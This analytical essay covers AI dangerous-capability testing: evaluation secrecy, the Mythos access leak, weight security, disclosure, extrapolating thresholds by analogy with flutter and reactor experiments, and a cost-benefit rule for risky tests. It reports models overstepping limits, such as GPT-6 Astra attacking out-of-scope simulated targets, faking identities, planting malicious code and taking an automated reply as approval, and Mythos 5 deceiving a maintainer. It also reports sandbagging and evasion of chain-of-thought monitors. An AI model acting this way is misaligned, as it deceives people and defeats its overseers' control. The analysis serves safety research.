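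Testers also keep tests private for reasons unrelated to danger. *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery* (2026) introduces VirBench, a benchmark for AI systems that retrieve data about viruses. Its developers share the full set only on request, to keep the answers out of future models' training data. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company is keeping a test private to protect the public, the test's accuracy or the company's reputation.

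Secrecy of any kind makes test results harder to judge. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that outsiders could clearly interpret only the benchmark results in developers' reports, because benchmarks usually come with example questions. For the other evaluations, outsiders had too little information to tell what a score meant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, also reports that many developers do not explain how they ran their tests or how the results affected their judgment of the danger. If a developer reports that a model is below a danger threshold, outsiders need to know whether the test was hard enough to detect a model above it.

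### Who could misuse a tested model

Even if testers published nothing, somebody could misuse the model itself. A thief could copy the weights, or an employee of the developer or an outside tester could use the model for something other than the test. Misuse on the developer's servers leaves records, and the developer can cut off access, but a thief can run the model on other computers, where the developer can't monitor it or shut it down.

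All of these people would get the most out of a version without safeguards. Developers call a model "helpful-only" if they have trained it to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Testers prefer these versions. An attacker who had one could ask for harmful help directly, whereas with a released model they would have to get past its refusals and the classifiers around it, and might lose their account trying.

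*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside testers' access into three depths. With black-box access, testers can only send the model questions and read its answers. With grey-box access, they also see some of its internal workings. With white-box access, they see all of those workings and can train the model further. Deeper access helps testers find capabilities that questions alone would miss, but also makes it easier to tamper with the model, work out its design or steal its weights. Testers who can study the model's safety classifiers may also learn how to get past them.

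The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking or misusing the model during a test, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person does so is about 5% for 50 people and 86% for 2,000.

Extra testers may be worth the risk, because they also raise *d*, the chance of discovering that a model has crossed a threshold. With the invented monthly risks used earlier, raising *d* from 50% to 80% removes another 0.72 percentage points of risk. If one leak in ten led to serious harm, 50 extra people would add about 0.5 points, so inviting them would slightly reduce the total risk. Inviting 2,000 would add 8.6 points. On these numbers, giving a few good testers the access they need is better than giving a large group any access at all.

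### Unauthorized access to Mythos

Anthropic had a leak of this kind in April 2026, although it had restricted its Mythos Preview model to about 40 companies. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it and had used it regularly since.

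One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company, to locate the model. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign of the activity spreading beyond the contractor's systems. Bloomberg's source claimed that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

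According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the group had not used Mythos for cyberattacks. The reports describe people using the model, not copying its weights. If that is all that happened, Anthropic could end the problem by closing the route they had used, but that would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy.

David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people had probably had access through the approved companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". This fits the arithmetic above. He also concluded that China must have got in already, which is a guess. The success of one small group makes it likely that a state could have got in, but does not show that any state did.

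Three months earlier, Charnock and colleagues had argued that developers could probably manage the risks of outside access. They suggested accounts that expire, permissions limited to what each tester needs, records of who did what, and interfaces that let testers study a model without receiving its weights. These precautions are sensible, and some might have stopped the forum group, but a developer that shares a model has to rely on every contractor to apply them.

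### Protecting weights and know-how

How much protection a model needs depends on who is likely to want it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research organization RAND, studies this question. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights, considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, and defines five levels of security. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the study, and his company later helped run the misconfigured tests in which Claude broke into real organizations, so even specialists in protecting models can leave a connection open.

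RAND extended the scheme in July 2026. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied it to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They found 44 ways for an attacker to get hold of these, and again defined five levels:

| Security level | Attackers it is meant to stop | What protecting know-how takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Amateurs and opportunistic criminals | Ordinary good security, with access limited to people who need it |
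| 3 | Organized criminals and insiders | Formal classification of information, separated networks, checks on staff and suppliers |
| 4 and 5 | Highly capable states | Isolated facilities, intensive vetting, limits on researchers' travel and communication |

Know-how is harder to protect than weights, partly because it is much smaller. If a developer limits the traffic leaving its servers to 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte weight file would take more than nine days to get out, which gives security staff time to notice. A 2,000-character prompt would take less than two milliseconds, and a tester could also memorize the idea behind it and walk out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to give know-how away. The experts they consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit people's mistakes. Methods of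 elicitation leak in the same ways.

SecurityWeek reported that the 2024 study cast doubt on whether current methods could secure future models that have to interact with the internet. The strongest protection, keeping a model in an isolated facility, would make both theft and escape harder. But outside testers would have to work inside the facility, so tests would be slower and fewer people could take part.

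### What disclosure can repair

Secrecy also keeps defenders from learning what they face. The argument for telling them is strongest for software flaws, because someone can fix the software. Anthropic wrote in April that over 99% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found still had no patch, and that publishing their details would be "irresponsible". It published details only of some patched flaws and began reporting others privately to maintainers.

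For flaws still awaiting disclosure, Anthropic lists a hash, a short code calculated from a description of the flaw. In practice, nobody can work backwards from the code to the description, so the list gives attackers nothing to use. Once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recalculate the code and check that it matches, which confirms that the company had already found the flaw when it listed the hash. A developer could list a hash for a set of dangerous test questions in the same way, but it might never be safe to publish the questions.

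Repair takes a long time. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Reviewers could not keep up with the discoveries and had checked only 6,376 of almost 38,000 possible flaws. A patch protects only the users who install it, and Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits before most users installed the patches. Well-staffed projects can move faster. Mozilla, for example, used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox. Disclosure to maintainers helps defenders, but the details stay dangerous until users install the patches.

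A recipe for a poison or a pathogen cannot be patched the way software can. A software maintainer can send a correction to every user in a day, while doctors may need years to develop a treatment and then have to get it to patients. Nobody can recall a recipe after people have copied it. Testers therefore have good reason never to publish this kind of output, and to share it only with the few people who need it to prepare countermeasures.

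Whether to disclose a method of elicitation depends on who controls the model. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, a tester who reports a prompt that defeats its refusals gives the developer a chance to block it. The developer cannot change copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. Other testers also need good methods, or they will underestimate what their models can do. Sharing the methods privately among testers is a reasonable compromise, although each additional person could leak them.

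The mere fact that a model can do something dangerous is often worth publishing. METR argues that the public has a right to know what developers are building so that it can prepare. For example, people who know that a model can produce lifelike images of any scene can protect themselves by being suitably suspicious of photographs. METR does not ask developers to announce every capability immediately, and it accepts that secrecy gives some protection.

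The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that if someone announces a dangerous capability in a tool that is already public, there may be little anyone can do. Before release, the developer can still add safeguards or withhold the model, and governments can prepare.

Keeping the news secret also works only for a while. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs $100 million of computing to train would need about $12.5 million two years later, even if computing got no cheaper. By then many more organizations could build such a model and discover its abilities. Bostrom adds that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can persuade an adversary that it is valuable. A developer that delays the news should therefore use the time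 to warn the people who can strengthen defenses before others reach the same capability.

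## Estimating a danger threshold without reaching it

Escape, leaks and theft all do more harm once a model has crossed a danger threshold, so a developer would like to know where the threshold lies before training such a model. Test pilots and reactor physicists have long handled a similar problem by taking measurements at safe levels and extrapolating. Pilots estimate the speed at which an aircraft would shake itself apart, and physicists estimate how much fuel will sustain a chain reaction.

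### Flutter

Flutter is a vibration that draws energy from the passing air and can tear an aircraft apart. A wing jolted at low airspeed swings a few times and settles. The swings shrink in proportion to e^(−ζω*t*), where *t* is time, ω depends on how fast the wing vibrates, and ζ, the damping ratio, determines how soon it settles. As the aircraft nears its flutter speed, ζ falls toward zero. Above that speed, ζ is negative and each swing is larger than the last.

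In a flutter test, the crew holds a steady airspeed, shakes the structure and measures the damping. They repeat this at higher airspeeds, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the speed at which damping would be zero. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first formal test to Germany in 1935, when von Schlippe vibrated an aircraft at increasing airspeeds and plotted the amplitude of its response. The Germans used his method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during a test. The probable causes were inadequate shaking equipment and poor recording instruments.

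A flutter test can make a faulty aircraft look safe if it doesn't shake the aircraft hard enough. In 1986 a Transavia PL12 showed no flutter in tests that relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence to shake it. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. Similarly, an AI evaluation can make a dangerous model look safe if it does a poor job of eliciting the model's capabilities.

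Kehoe still considered flutter tests hazardous in 1995. Crews have to fly close to the flutter speed before they get a warning, and a few more knots can turn a stable aircraft into an unstable one. Damping may also follow a curve that low-speed measurements do not reveal. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* (Stringham and Lenk, 1958) describes one case in which engineers predicted flutter by extrapolating from lower speeds, and another in which they could make no valid extrapolation. The work began after an aircraft fluttered at a lower speed than it had already flown.

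Because flutter tests rarely reach flutter, engineers seldom learn how accurate their predictions were. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compared five methods on a small wing that NASA had designed to flutter in flight. The wing was 18 inches long, weighed 2.66 pounds and flew attached to an F-15 fighter. Engineers took measurements at 21 combinations of speed and altitude over four flights. On the last one, flutter destroyed the wing at about 460 knots.

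Four of the methods use only flight data. Below about 350 knots, their predictions were scattered and some of the fitted curves gave no usable flutter speed, because the damping measurements had not yet shown any trend toward instability. Above 350 knots, the predictions converged on the correct flutter speed. The remaining method, the flutterometer, combines flight data with a computer model of the wing and calculates a worst case from the mismatch between them. Its estimate was reasonable almost immediately and stayed a little too low throughout.

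Lind also made separate predictions at each Mach number, which is speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

| Method | Predicted flutter speed at Mach 0.65 (feet per second) | Predicted flutter speed at Mach 0.80 (feet per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Damping extrapolation | none | 882 |
| Envelope function | none | 884 |
| Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin | none | 870 |
| Autoregressive model | 2,867 | 886 |
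| Flutterometer | 741 | 852 |
| Reference value | 749 | 871 |

The reference value at Mach 0.65 comes from a model, because the wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, but a prediction almost four times too high is still useless. At Mach 0.80 all five methods were within about 2%, but three slightly overestimated the flutter speed, which is the dangerous kind of error. Lind suggests using the flutterometer at low speeds and relying more on flight data near the speed it predicts. Crews therefore get their most accurate predictions during the most dangerous part of the test.

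### An aircraft that flew past flutter

NASA took an uncrewed aircraft, the X-56A, past its flutter speed in 2018 and 2019. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes how its control system moved flaps along the wings to suppress the vibration. The aircraft weighed up to 525 pounds and had a 28-foot wingspan. There were originally two, but the other crashed on its first takeoff with flexible wings.

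The engineers raised the speed by 10 knots at a time. At each speed they jolted the wings with a quick movement of the outer flaps, and continued only if the damping ratio was above 0.04 with the control system working. Once the predicted flutter speed was within 10 knots, they cut the steps to 5 knots. Predictions made at low speeds were far off, but by 10 knots below flutter they were accurate to within 1 knot. Flutter began at 111 to 114 knots, depending on how much fuel was on board, and the aircraft flew on to 120 knots.

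The engineers observed the flutter directly by freezing the flaps for a few oscillations and then switching the control system back on. At about 2 knots past the flutter speed, the aircraft was close to the test's limits by the third oscillation, so they did not fly any faster with the flaps frozen.

NASA could do this because the control system could return the wing to rest and a crash would not have killed a pilot. AI testers can also switch a model's safeguards off and on, but switching them back on does not recover a file the model has already sent out.

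### Adding fuel to a reactor

A chain reaction is critical when it just sustains itself. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, a chain of neutrons dies out, but a steady source keeps starting new chains. Each neutron from the source then leads to a total of

*M* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

neutrons, counting itself. This total, *M*, is the multiplication. It is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99, and it grows without limit as *k* approaches 1. A plot of *M* would therefore run off the top of the page. Physicists plot 1/*M* instead, which equals 1 − *k* and falls to zero at the critical point. A detector's count rate rises roughly in proportion to *M*, so they can use one divided by the count rate without knowing the strength of the source.

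In an invented example, 1/*M* is 0.50 with 10 kilograms of fuel and 0.30 with 14. It has fallen by 0.05 per kilogram, so the line through the two points reaches zero at 20 kilograms. If the rule is to add at most half of the remaining 6 kilograms, the physicists may add 3, for a total of 17.

They stop halfway because the line may be a curve. If it were straight, 1/*M* would be 0.15 at 17 kilograms. Suppose they measure 0.12. The new line falls by 0.06 per kilogram and reaches zero at 19 kilograms, so they may add only one more kilogram. If they had trusted the first line and gone straight to 19.5 kilograms, they would have passed the critical point.

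Harms (2011) teaches the same rule in *Critical Experiment Training at Sandia*. Each new load is halfway between the current load and the projected critical one. In his example, the staff start with 836 fuel rods and then increase the load to 895. The first projection puts the critical point at 1,011 rods, so the rule allows 953, and they stop at 950. The projection then rises to 1,033 rods and, after the next load, to 1,054. The true figure is 1,059.6. The first projection was about 5% too low, which is an error on the safe side, and the last, made with 1,055 rods in place, was off by less than two rods. Nobody stays in the reactor room while water fills the tank and the detectors count, and the staff drain the tank before anyone goes back in.

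Harms also demonstrates a case where the projection fails. Staff bring two blocks of fuel rods together in water, one row at a time. At first 1/*M* falls, because more neutrons cross from one block to the other. With three rows between the blocks, extrapolating one detector's readings puts the critical point at 2.7 rows. But at two rows the count rate has dropped, and the blocks never become critical. Closing the gap removes water that slows the neutrons, and slower neutrons sustain this reaction better.

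Moving two pieces of fuel apart does not always make them safer, contrary to what someone might expect. When the experiment is reversed, starting with the blocks touching, a gap of three rows raises the count rate on the same detector twelvefold.

Physicists can also reverse a step toward the threshold. Under *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, the instructions for first starting the Raleigh Reactor, staff added 400 grams of uranium-235 in solution, compared with an expected critical mass of 715 grams, give or take 50. They then added 100 grams at a time and extrapolated the critical mass again after each addition. Whoever added solution had to be ready to withdraw the same amount immediately. Slightly exceeding the critical mass would not have been hazardous, because the reaction weakened as the solution warmed.

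### What a projection needs

In both fields, testers can measure a quantity whose value at the threshold is known from theory, and the quantity usually approaches that value smoothly. Damping is zero at the onset of flutter in any aircraft, and 1/*M* is zero at the critical point in any reactor. Projections of the threshold fail when the quantity does not change smoothly, as with the NASA wing, whose damping was flat at low speed, or the two blocks of fuel.

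AI testers can measure quantities such as a model's success rate, the length of the tasks it completes and the cost of each success, but no theory predicts what any of these will be at a danger threshold. A model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks is better at hacking than one that solves 40%, but nobody knows whether the threshold is at 50%, at 90% or beyond what the tasks can measure. OpenAI therefore had to rely on judgment in Astra's case.

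A single number might not be enough in any case. For a Critical model, OpenAI wants safeguards against severe harm both from people misusing the model and from the model taking unauthorized action. One of these risks could rise while the other stayed the same.

### Buffers measured in computing power

Developers who do not know exactly where a threshold is can leave a safety buffer below it. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold rise in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods). The company meant the tests to give a warning below the level it considered dangerous, so that the next model would not pass that level unnoticed.

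This resembles the steps in a flutter test, except that the X-56A's engineers directly controlled the relevant quantity, airspeed, and knew that the next test would be 5 knots faster. An AI developer can decide to use four times as much computing power without knowing how much hacking ability that will add.

Past trends give a rough idea of how soon a model might reach a danger threshold. In December 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that the length of some cyber tasks AI can do unaided was doubling about every eight months. Suppose testers expect danger when a model can do tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and set their alarm at 10 hours. That buffer is two doublings, or 16 months at the 2025 rate. If progress sped up to a doubling every four months, the same buffer would last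 eight months. If a new model were three doublings ahead of the last, it could pass both the alarm and the threshold at once. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the largest gain between two tests, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

The developer also has to stop when a model reaches the buffer. The halfway rule would give little protection to reactor staff who kept adding fuel because another laboratory was doing the same. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy around risk reports and safety roadmaps, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

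### A jump from none to all

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had spent five months building. Its earlier practice networks contained a planted route for an attacker to find, but this one did not. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, but GPT-6.2 Astra did.

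GPT‑5.6 Sol failed every time, as AISI had expected. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the model's successor, GPT‑6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra in all 12. If the runs were independent, 11 successes out of 11 would rule out, with 95% confidence, a true success rate below about 76%. A tester who extrapolated from the earlier failures would have predicted that GPT‑6 Astra would fail too.

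The network was easier than AISI intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Some Windows protections were off, and no security team was watching. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organization. These faults partly excuse AISI's forecast, but GPT‑5.6 Sol presumably faced the same network, so they do not explain the difference between the models.

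A steady improvement can look like a jump if testers count only complete successes. Suppose an attack has 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it completes the attack in 0.8²⁰, or about 1%, of runs. At 90% per step it completes 12%, at 95% it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. Testers who scored each step separately would have seen the rise coming. They could not easily do this for Zero Energy, because AISI had not set a path, so there was no fixed list of steps to score.

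Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggests that the underlying change was more gradual. Irregular compared GPT‑5.6 Sol and GPT‑6 Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that it grades as Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. Astra did better than Sol at the first three levels but left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved, and neither model solved an Elite one. The gap between the two models can therefore look large or fairly small, depending on the test.

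Once a model succeeds every time, testers can't learn more from its success rate, but they can still learn from its time and cost. GPT‑6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 to solve Zero Energy, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT‑6 Astra. Time and cost change gradually, so their trends are easier to follow. But testers can't use them to determine the cost at which an attack becomes a severe danger, because that depends on who might pay for it and how well the targets defend themselves.

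### Forecasts from small models and rare successes

A developer can also train several small models, plot their performance against computing power and extend the line to the large model it plans to build. This has worked for a model's average error in predicting text, which tends to fall smoothly as computing power increases. But developers have no formula for predicting from that error whether a model will be able to break into a network.

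Rare successes may give an earlier warning. Four models, each larger than the last, might succeed at a dangerous task once in 10,000 runs, once in 1,000, once in 100 and once in 10. On a scale where each step is a factor of ten, these success rates form a straight line, and testers could predict the fourth from the first three. A tester who gave each model only 20 runs would probably miss the pattern. The third model would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once and the fourth an 88% chance, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

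To measure a rate of one in 10,000, however, testers need tens of thousands of runs. At GPT‑6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 10,000 runs would cost about $1.7 million and take more than 17 years of running time, though testers could run many copies at once. They can afford that many runs much more easily for short questions than for long attacks. They would also run the dangerous task thousands of times, and the sandbox would have to contain the model every time.

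Extending the line also assumes that the larger model will approach the task in the same way. On Zero Energy, both Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security. AISI had not seen this kind of behavior on its earlier networks, and a forecast based on how often weaker models succeeded with known methods would have missed it. The flutter methods have a similar weakness, because a prediction for one kind of vibration does not cover another kind that begins at a different speed. On the X-56A, though, engineers had predicted the second kind from the structure of the wings.

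### Easier tasks as a warning

A precursor task is an easier task that a model should master before it can do the dangerous one. Testers who want to know whether a model could take over a hardened network might first ask it to find a known flaw in a single program. As long as the model fails, they have some reason to think it can't carry out the harder attack, and they don't have to run that attack.

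Testing a model on an easier precursor task works best when the dangerous task depends on it. An attacker who breaks into a system through a software flaw has to find the flaw or learn of it from someone else, so finding flaws is a good precursor if nobody supplies them. Skill with one particular hacking program is a poor precursor, because a model that writes its own tools may never need that program.

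Testers usually rank tasks by how hard people find them, but that order does not always hold for models. The UK department reported that a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time in 2025, one that might require up to ten years of experience. In the same year, models succeeded at only around 50% of apprentice-level tasks, a rate that would be surprising in a human expert.

GPT‑6 Astra is a clearer example. OpenAI had classed it as Critical, and during Irregular's tests it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely deployed software and mobile systems. Yet it had not solved most of the Medium challenges. A developer that waited for a model to clear the Medium and Hard levels before preparing for Critical models would have been unprepared for Astra. This is not a fault in the benchmark, because Irregular did not design its levels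 to mark OpenAI's threshold. But testers cannot assume that models will master graded tasks in order of difficulty unless they have checked.

Precursor tasks are still useful as warnings. If a model succeeds at one, testers have a reason to improve the sandbox before running harder tests. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model may reach the dangerous ability in another way.

### Simulated targets

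Testers can also let a model attack simulated targets. If everything the model can reach is simulated, including the websites, the software projects and the people who answer its messages, it can attempt a dangerous act in full without harming anyone outside the test. Testers can add protection by putting one sandbox inside another, so that a model that breaks out of the inner one is still inside the outer one when they notice.

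In September 2026, AISI published a test of this kind on a pre-release version of GPT‑6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation in which the model could go beyond its assigned targets and attack software that other people use. Astra invented identities to deceive developers, argued from fake accounts against accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects. It completed such an attack in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT‑5.5.

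AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

In July, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real maintainer. AISI's simulation used fictional developers, so the institute learned how often a model would attempt such deception without making anyone an unwitting test subject. Of the ways to study a dangerous act without its consequences, this is probably the closest to a contained crash test.

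The percentages are harder to carry over to other settings. OpenAI's own test with tempting targets had ranked the same two models in the opposite order, with Astra behaving better. Both results can be right, because a model's behavior depends on its situation, instructions and goal. So neither percentage is a property of the model in the way that damping is a property of a wing at a given speed, and testers cannot extrapolate from one test to the other.

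AISI also needed earlier incidents to learn from before it could build the simulation. It thinks this method could be used much more widely to find related failures, but considers detecting entirely new kinds of failure an urgent and unsolved problem. Flutter engineers also face new designs, but they can use the equations of motion to work out what kinds of vibration to look for.

### Models that recognize a test

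AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its September result. Astra may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and behaved differently because of them. A model might behave better because it suspects someone is watching, or worse because, like Mythos 5 in Anthropic's test, it thinks nobody real can be hurt. The 29.2% could therefore be too high or too low as an estimate of what Astra would do to real targets.

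More realistic simulations would be harder for models to recognize, but small mistakes can reveal them, and models keep getting better at detecting details. Testers might search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has identified the situation as a possible test. If they find none, the model may have failed to recognize the simulation, or it may have recognized it without writing that down.

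A model that recognizes a capability evaluation could also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that when researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag without detection. It could also sometimes carry out simulated sabotage without being caught by OpenAI's internal monitors, which read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. OpenAI concluded that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

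Astra did this because researchers told it to, which shows that it can but not that it is inclined to. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and in the company's broader tests Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT‑5.6 Sol. Testers therefore have to allow for deliberate underperformance, but there is little evidence so far that it has spoiled a real evaluation, though it would be hard to detect if it had.

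Passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models might hide their ability. Suppose, for illustration, that testers think a model has a 20% chance of being past a danger threshold. Their test catches 90% of dangerous models that try their best, and no safe model fails it. If every model tries its best, a model that passes has about a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. If half of the dangerous models instead hide their ability well enough to pass, the test misses 55% of dangerous models, and a model that passes has about a 12% chance of being dangerous.

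Repeating the test would not help much. With enough attempts, the testers could catch every dangerous model that was trying to do well. That would reduce the first figure almost to zero, but the second only to about 11%, because a model that hides its ability once can do so every time. When a beam passes a proof test, the jack may have been miscalibrated or a crack may have gone unnoticed, but the beam can't have deliberately distorted the result.

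Sandbagging can only lower a score, so it gives no reason to doubt a success. According to Engadget, AISI treats its Zero Energy results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities, which it thinks are probably higher.

When a model scores low, testers need separate evidence that it was trying. They can compare its results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks of similar difficulty and look for a gap that nothing else explains. They can also train a copy on the dangerous tasks and see whether its score rises faster than a little practice would explain. If it does, the original model was probably holding back, and the testers now have a copy that no longer does.

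## Whether the case for testing to the threshold survives

Forecasts, precursor tasks and simulations can reduce a developer's uncertainty about a new model but cannot remove it. Eventually a developer will have a trained model that may be past a danger threshold, and will have to decide whether to run a test that could do harm if the model is past it.

### The decision rule for a dangerous test

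The decision rule for a dangerous test uses six quantities when the cost of a specimen is left out. Some of the letters for these quantities had other meanings in the earlier calculation of monthly risks.

- *q* is the chance that the model is past the threshold.
- *s* is the chance that, if it is, the test shows this and the developer acts on it.
- *d* is the chance that releasing such a model unawares does severe harm.
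- *h* is the chance that the test itself does severe harm, if the model is past the threshold.
- *L* is the size of the loss in either case.
- *c* is the running cost of the test.

A developer that releases the model untested faces an expected loss of *q* × *d* × *L*. A test removes the fraction *s* of that loss, but adds its own cost and risk. The developer should therefore run it when

*q* × *s* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *q* × *h* × *L*.

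Suppose that *q* is 10%, *s* is 80%, *d* is 5%, *L* is $1,000 million and *c* is $1 million. The left side is then $4 million. If *h* is 0.2%, the right side is $1.2 million and the test is worth running. If *h* is 5%, the right side is $6 million and the test is not worth running, even though it is cheap and would probably detect a dangerous model. The two sides are equal when *h* is 3%.

If *c* is very small compared with the possible loss, *q* cancels out and the developer only needs to know whether *s* × *d* is greater than *h*. A developer can therefore sometimes decide without knowing how likely the model is to be dangerous. On August 7, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It did not need a more exact estimate to justify further tests, but it did need good reason to think the tests were safe. The company planned to increase both testing and security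 while it slowed Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Increasing them together was sensible because more testing tends to raise both *s* and *h*.

The value of *s* may well be lower than 80%. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not warned it of misalignment that severe. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing evaluations had missed. Both cases concern a model's behavior and not its capability. But if *s* were only 30%, the left side of the example would fall to $1.5 million, and the test would be worth running only if *h* were below 0.5%. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, *s* is zero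 and the test prevents no harm.

Testers can also choose a weaker test. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Suppose such restrictions cut *h* from 5% to 0.05% but also hide some of the model's ability, so that *s* falls from 80% to 30%. The two sides are then $1.5 million and $1.05 million, so the weaker test is worth running although the stronger one was not. OpenAI measured the reduction itself, in a test based on an incident it already understood, so testers may not get the same reduction elsewhere.

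Better tasks might lower *h* without lowering *s* much. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. Agents stuck on a task kept looking for other ways to get the answer, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. Testers can check that a task has a solution before they set thousands of agents to work on it. They should not drop every unsolved task, because a first success on one may be the earliest sign of a new ability.

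### What happens without the test

The rule assumes that a developer would otherwise release the model. If the developer would instead shelve an untested model, the test prevents no harm from release. The test may still be worth running because it could show that the model is safe to sell.

Suppose that releasing a safe model is worth $20 million and that the test never raises a false alarm. In the 90% of cases where the model is below the threshold, the test lets the developer release the model, for an expected gain of $18 million. Running the test costs $1 million, and the dangerous models it misses cause another $1 million of expected harm. The test itself adds $0.2 million of expected harm if *h* is 0.2%, and $5 million if *h* is 5%. The expected net gain is $15.8 million in the first case and $11 million in the second.

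The company would therefore have a commercial reason to run even the riskier test. But expected harm has risen from about zero to $1.2 million or $6 million, and much of it would fall on people who get none of the revenue. A developer in this position has to argue that the model's benefits justify the risk to outsiders, as it would for any other hazardous product, because it cannot defend the test as a safety measure.

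Shelving a model must also mean that nobody uses it. If employees connect an untested model to the company's code and email, the developer has skipped the test but still faces much of the danger. OpenAI paused access to its long-task model when the new failures appeared, and restored limited access after building new evaluations and monitoring. It could do this because it had kept the first trial small.

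OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If that is right, shelving one model only delays the danger, and a test could give defenders useful warning. This favors testing only if the developer shares what it learns with the people who can act on it.

A company can avoid the problem by never training the model, but it has to decide that before there is anything to test. A developer that expects to need a test with an *h* of 5% should therefore count that risk when it decides whether to build the model. Once the model exists, the developer's only choices may be to run the test, shelve the model or release it without the test.

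### Thousands of runs

The chance *h* refers to a whole test, which may consist of thousands of runs. If each run has a chance *h*₁ of doing severe harm, and the runs are independent, then over *N* runs

*h* = 1 − (1 − *h*₁)ᴺ.

Cyber evaluations often run "many thousands of times", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The test in the example was worth running only if *h* was below 3%. To stay under that limit, the chance per run would have to be below about 1 in 33,000 for 1,000 runs, or about 1 in 330,000 for 10,000 runs. Anthropic's July rate of 1 in 23,500 would be too high for either, but it counted break-ins, and none of them caused a loss close to $1,000 million.

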